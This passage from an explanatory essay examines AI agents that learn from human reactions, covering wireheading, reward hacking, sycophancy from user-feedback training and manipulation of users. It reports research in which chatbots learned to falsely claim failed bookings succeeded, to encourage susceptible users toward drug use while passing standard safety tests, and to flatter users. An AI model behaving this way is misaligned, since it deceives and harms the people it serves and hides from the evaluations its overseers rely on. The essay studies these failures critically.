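This result depends on the agent using the same correct model to predict reactions and to interpret them. An agent with EMPATHIC's reaction mapping doesn't meet this condition, because the mapping's only input is the face. After a joke, the agent would still treat a pleased look as evidence about the roadblock and raise its probability that roadblocks are good to 0.6. Its average probability after one joke would be 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.56.

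The error grows with repetition. Each pleased look triples the odds that hitting roadblocks is good, and any other look halves them. If the bus hits ten roadblocks, tells ten jokes and gets nine pleased looks and one other, the odds go from 2 to 1 against to about 4,900 to 1 in favor, even though the observer may have hated every collision.

EMPATHIC's agent has no incentive to do this. The bus can't tell jokes, and the agent doesn't plan how its actions will change its beliefs. A household robot could still make the mistake by accident. If it apologized endearingly whenever it broke a glass, it would count its owner's smile at the apology as evidence in favor of breaking glasses.

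A designer could discard reactions that come just after a joke or an apology, or record people while the agent tells jokes at random moments and train the mapping to allow for the jokes. Both solutions require knowing in advance which actions affect people's faces for reasons unrelated to the task, and almost anything a robot does in front of a person might do so.

### Agents that plan to change their own beliefs

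The problem is worse if an agent plans ahead and judges its actions by the beliefs it will hold afterwards. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes an agent that uses a reward signal as evidence about a person's hidden utility function u, which gives each state s a value. The agent can tamper with its own sensors, which researchers call wireheading, so the reward r it observes may differ from the one the person meant to send.

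Their agent has two sets of beliefs. B contains its predictions about which states its actions lead to and which rewards it will then observe. C contains its beliefs about the utility function. It values an action a as follows:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. After observing a reward of r, the agent assigns probability only to utility functions that give the current state the value r. The average of u(s) under these beliefs is therefore r, so V(a) equals the reward the agent expects to observe. Although the agent is designed to learn what the person wants, it has the same reason to tamper with its sensors as an agent that maximizes reward.

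In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program can lose the game or reach a neutral position. The program assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one in which losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 in both. The program loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report +1. It values this plan at 1 because the report would lead it to infer that its owner wanted it to lose.

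The joking bus has the same problem. If observers react the same way to both kinds of bad object, the agent gives a bad roadblock an average value of −3. It values the collision at 0.6 · 6 + 0.4 · (−3) = 2.4 after a pleased look and at 0.2 · 6 + 0.8 · (−3) = −1.2 after any other look. Without a joke, these values average to zero. With a joke, they average 0.9 · 2.4 + 0.1 · (−1.2) = 2.04. An agent that plans with these numbers will choose to hit a roadblock and tell a joke rather than drive on an empty street, although it has learned nothing in favor of roadblocks.

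To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if the two sets of beliefs, B and C, give each reward the same probability in every state the action might lead to. In the joke example, the agent's beliefs about roadblocks imply a pleased look with probability 1/3, but it predicts one with probability 0.9 after a joke. The rule therefore excludes the joke without the designer having to list jokes as a form of manipulation.

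Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the expected posterior again equals the prior. The value of an action then becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by influencing it. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives.

One test of the idea used a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only among the permitted states, which under most settings all had a working sensor.

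It isn't obvious how to apply this to faces. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer needs some situations in which the signal is known to be reliable. Recordings of the agent doing only its task might provide them. With real people, predicted and implied reactions would never match exactly, so the rule would need some tolerance, which a planning agent could exploit. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works when the match is only approximate. They expect the same incentive to arise when an agent learns values from other signals, such as a person's actions or recommendations.

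An agent can also go wrong because of the hypotheses it considers. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that people value the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. An agent that learns from faces might similarly conclude that people want to be smiling. EMPATHIC's agent can't reach this conclusion, because the six rankings it considers concern only passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. A designer who added hypotheses to cover more human wishes might include the smiling hypothesis.

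### Chatbots trained on users' feedback

The best evidence about optimizing for reactions comes from chatbots. Their users mostly react by pressing buttons. This feedback is explicit, but it poses a similar problem to implicit feedback because a button press doesn't show what caused it.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers first trained a model to predict these reactions, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

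They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Helpfulness scores from another model fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one.

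Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, although users may have been grateful for the earlier help. An agent would make the same mistake if it credited a roadblock for a smile that a joke caused. An agent that treated hearts as evidence could avoid this mistake by comparing each goodbye only with other goodbyes.

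Goodbyes can't explain most of the increase in hearts, though. If the extra 2.1% of messages containing "bye" were each twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the heart rate by only about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues found that the trained versions were also more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and that hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Some users may have liked these conversations better. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from better conversations and how much from a tone that attracts hearts.

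This also bears on Hibbard's faith in accurate recognizers. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to attract hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of heart reactions. When Han and colleagues then used the score as a reward, training exposed a weakness that the high correlation had not revealed.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal,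 which had kept flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no test of the ratings by themselves, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem. It is clearer why the company's checks missed it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. Those reactions are a poor test for flattery because a system that has learned to please people is likely to get good ones.

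### Manipulating the few who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for behavior worse than flattery. To avoid the risk of harming real people, they used language models to simulate users and their ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, on conversations with high and low ratings. The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points in four kinds of situation.

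In one situation, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another situation, users described a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

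The researchers then made only some of these users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

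These results show what training can produce if some users reward harmful behavior, but not how common such users are. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and some descriptions hinted that they were gullible, although the effect persisted without such hints. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Still, the 2% result suggests that average behavior may be an unreliable check on a face-reading agent, because an agent that learned to charm a few susceptible people could look harmless in a test on 17 observers.

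### People who know that a machine is reading them

People can also manipulate the agent. Cui and colleagues list this among the risks of EMPATHIC. They give the example of a robot that has to move through busy hospital corridors without getting in the way. A visitor who knew that the robot adapted to facial expressions could scowl whenever it approached to make it take another route, where it might disturb someone else.

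An agent can allow for this by considering that a person may be pretending. Suppose it assumes that 30% of people scowl every time to get their way. The others scowl 60% of the time if the robot really bothers them and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The first scowl then favors the view that the robot is a bother by a factor of

(0.3 + 0.7 · 0.6) / (0.3 + 0.7 · 0.1) ≈ 1.9

If the agent assumed the scowl was sincere, the factor would be 6. The difference grows as the person keeps scowling. Ten scowls in a row would favor the same view by about 60 million to one if the agent assumed they were all sincere, but by only 1.01 to one if it allowed for pretense, because a pretender is much more likely than a sincere person to scowl ten times out of ten. But such an agent would also ignore someone who was truly bothered every time and always showed it.

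Some feigned reactions are well meant. Someone might exaggerate a frown to help the robot learn, but a mapping trained on people who weren't trying to teach may give that frown too much or too little weight. People may also hide their annoyance out of politeness once they know the robot is watching.

This creates a conflict with consent. EMPATHIC's participants consented to the study but received a fuller explanation only in a debriefing at the end. A company that sells a household robot can't postpone the explanation like that. If it clearly explains what the robot's camera is for, some people will start performing for the camera.

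Cui and colleagues also warn that others could use the method on people without their consent. A company or campaign could record how someone reacts to advertisements, political messages or online content, infer their views on sensitive topics, and use the results to make its messages more persuasive. EMPATHIC makes this easier in one respect, since people don't have to press a button or answer a question to reveal their reactions.

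### What EU law says

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could cover a warehouse robot that learns from workers' frowns how they want boxes stacked, or a tutoring robot that learns from pupils' faces at school.

Elsewhere, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. The National Law Review lists two new dates for high-risk systems, December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, and the earlier one applies to emotion recognition. Article 50 also requires organizations that use emotion recognition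 to tell the people exposed to it, except for some uses in criminal investigations. Under the Act's timetable, this duty starts on August 2, 2026.

It is unsettled whether these rules cover EMPATHIC's method. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Measurements of a person's facial movements very probably count as biometric data, but the network outputs probabilities for reward values, not emotions. A manufacturer could argue that these values describe the event rather than the person's feelings.

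The argument looks weak, because the network can estimate a reward value only from signs that the person was pleased or displeased. The Act's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, list satisfaction as an emotion. They exclude the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or frown, but only if the system doesn't use it to infer an emotion. The manufacturer has a somewhat better case under the workplace ban, which mentions emotions but not intentions, so the manufacturer could claim that its robot infers only what workers want.

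The Act doesn't apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, so an experiment like EMPATHIC's would probably fall outside it. Article 50's duty to tell people about emotion recognition also doesn't apply to someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The owner of a household robot therefore wouldn't have to tell guests under that article that it was learning from their faces, though the manufacturer would still have duties.
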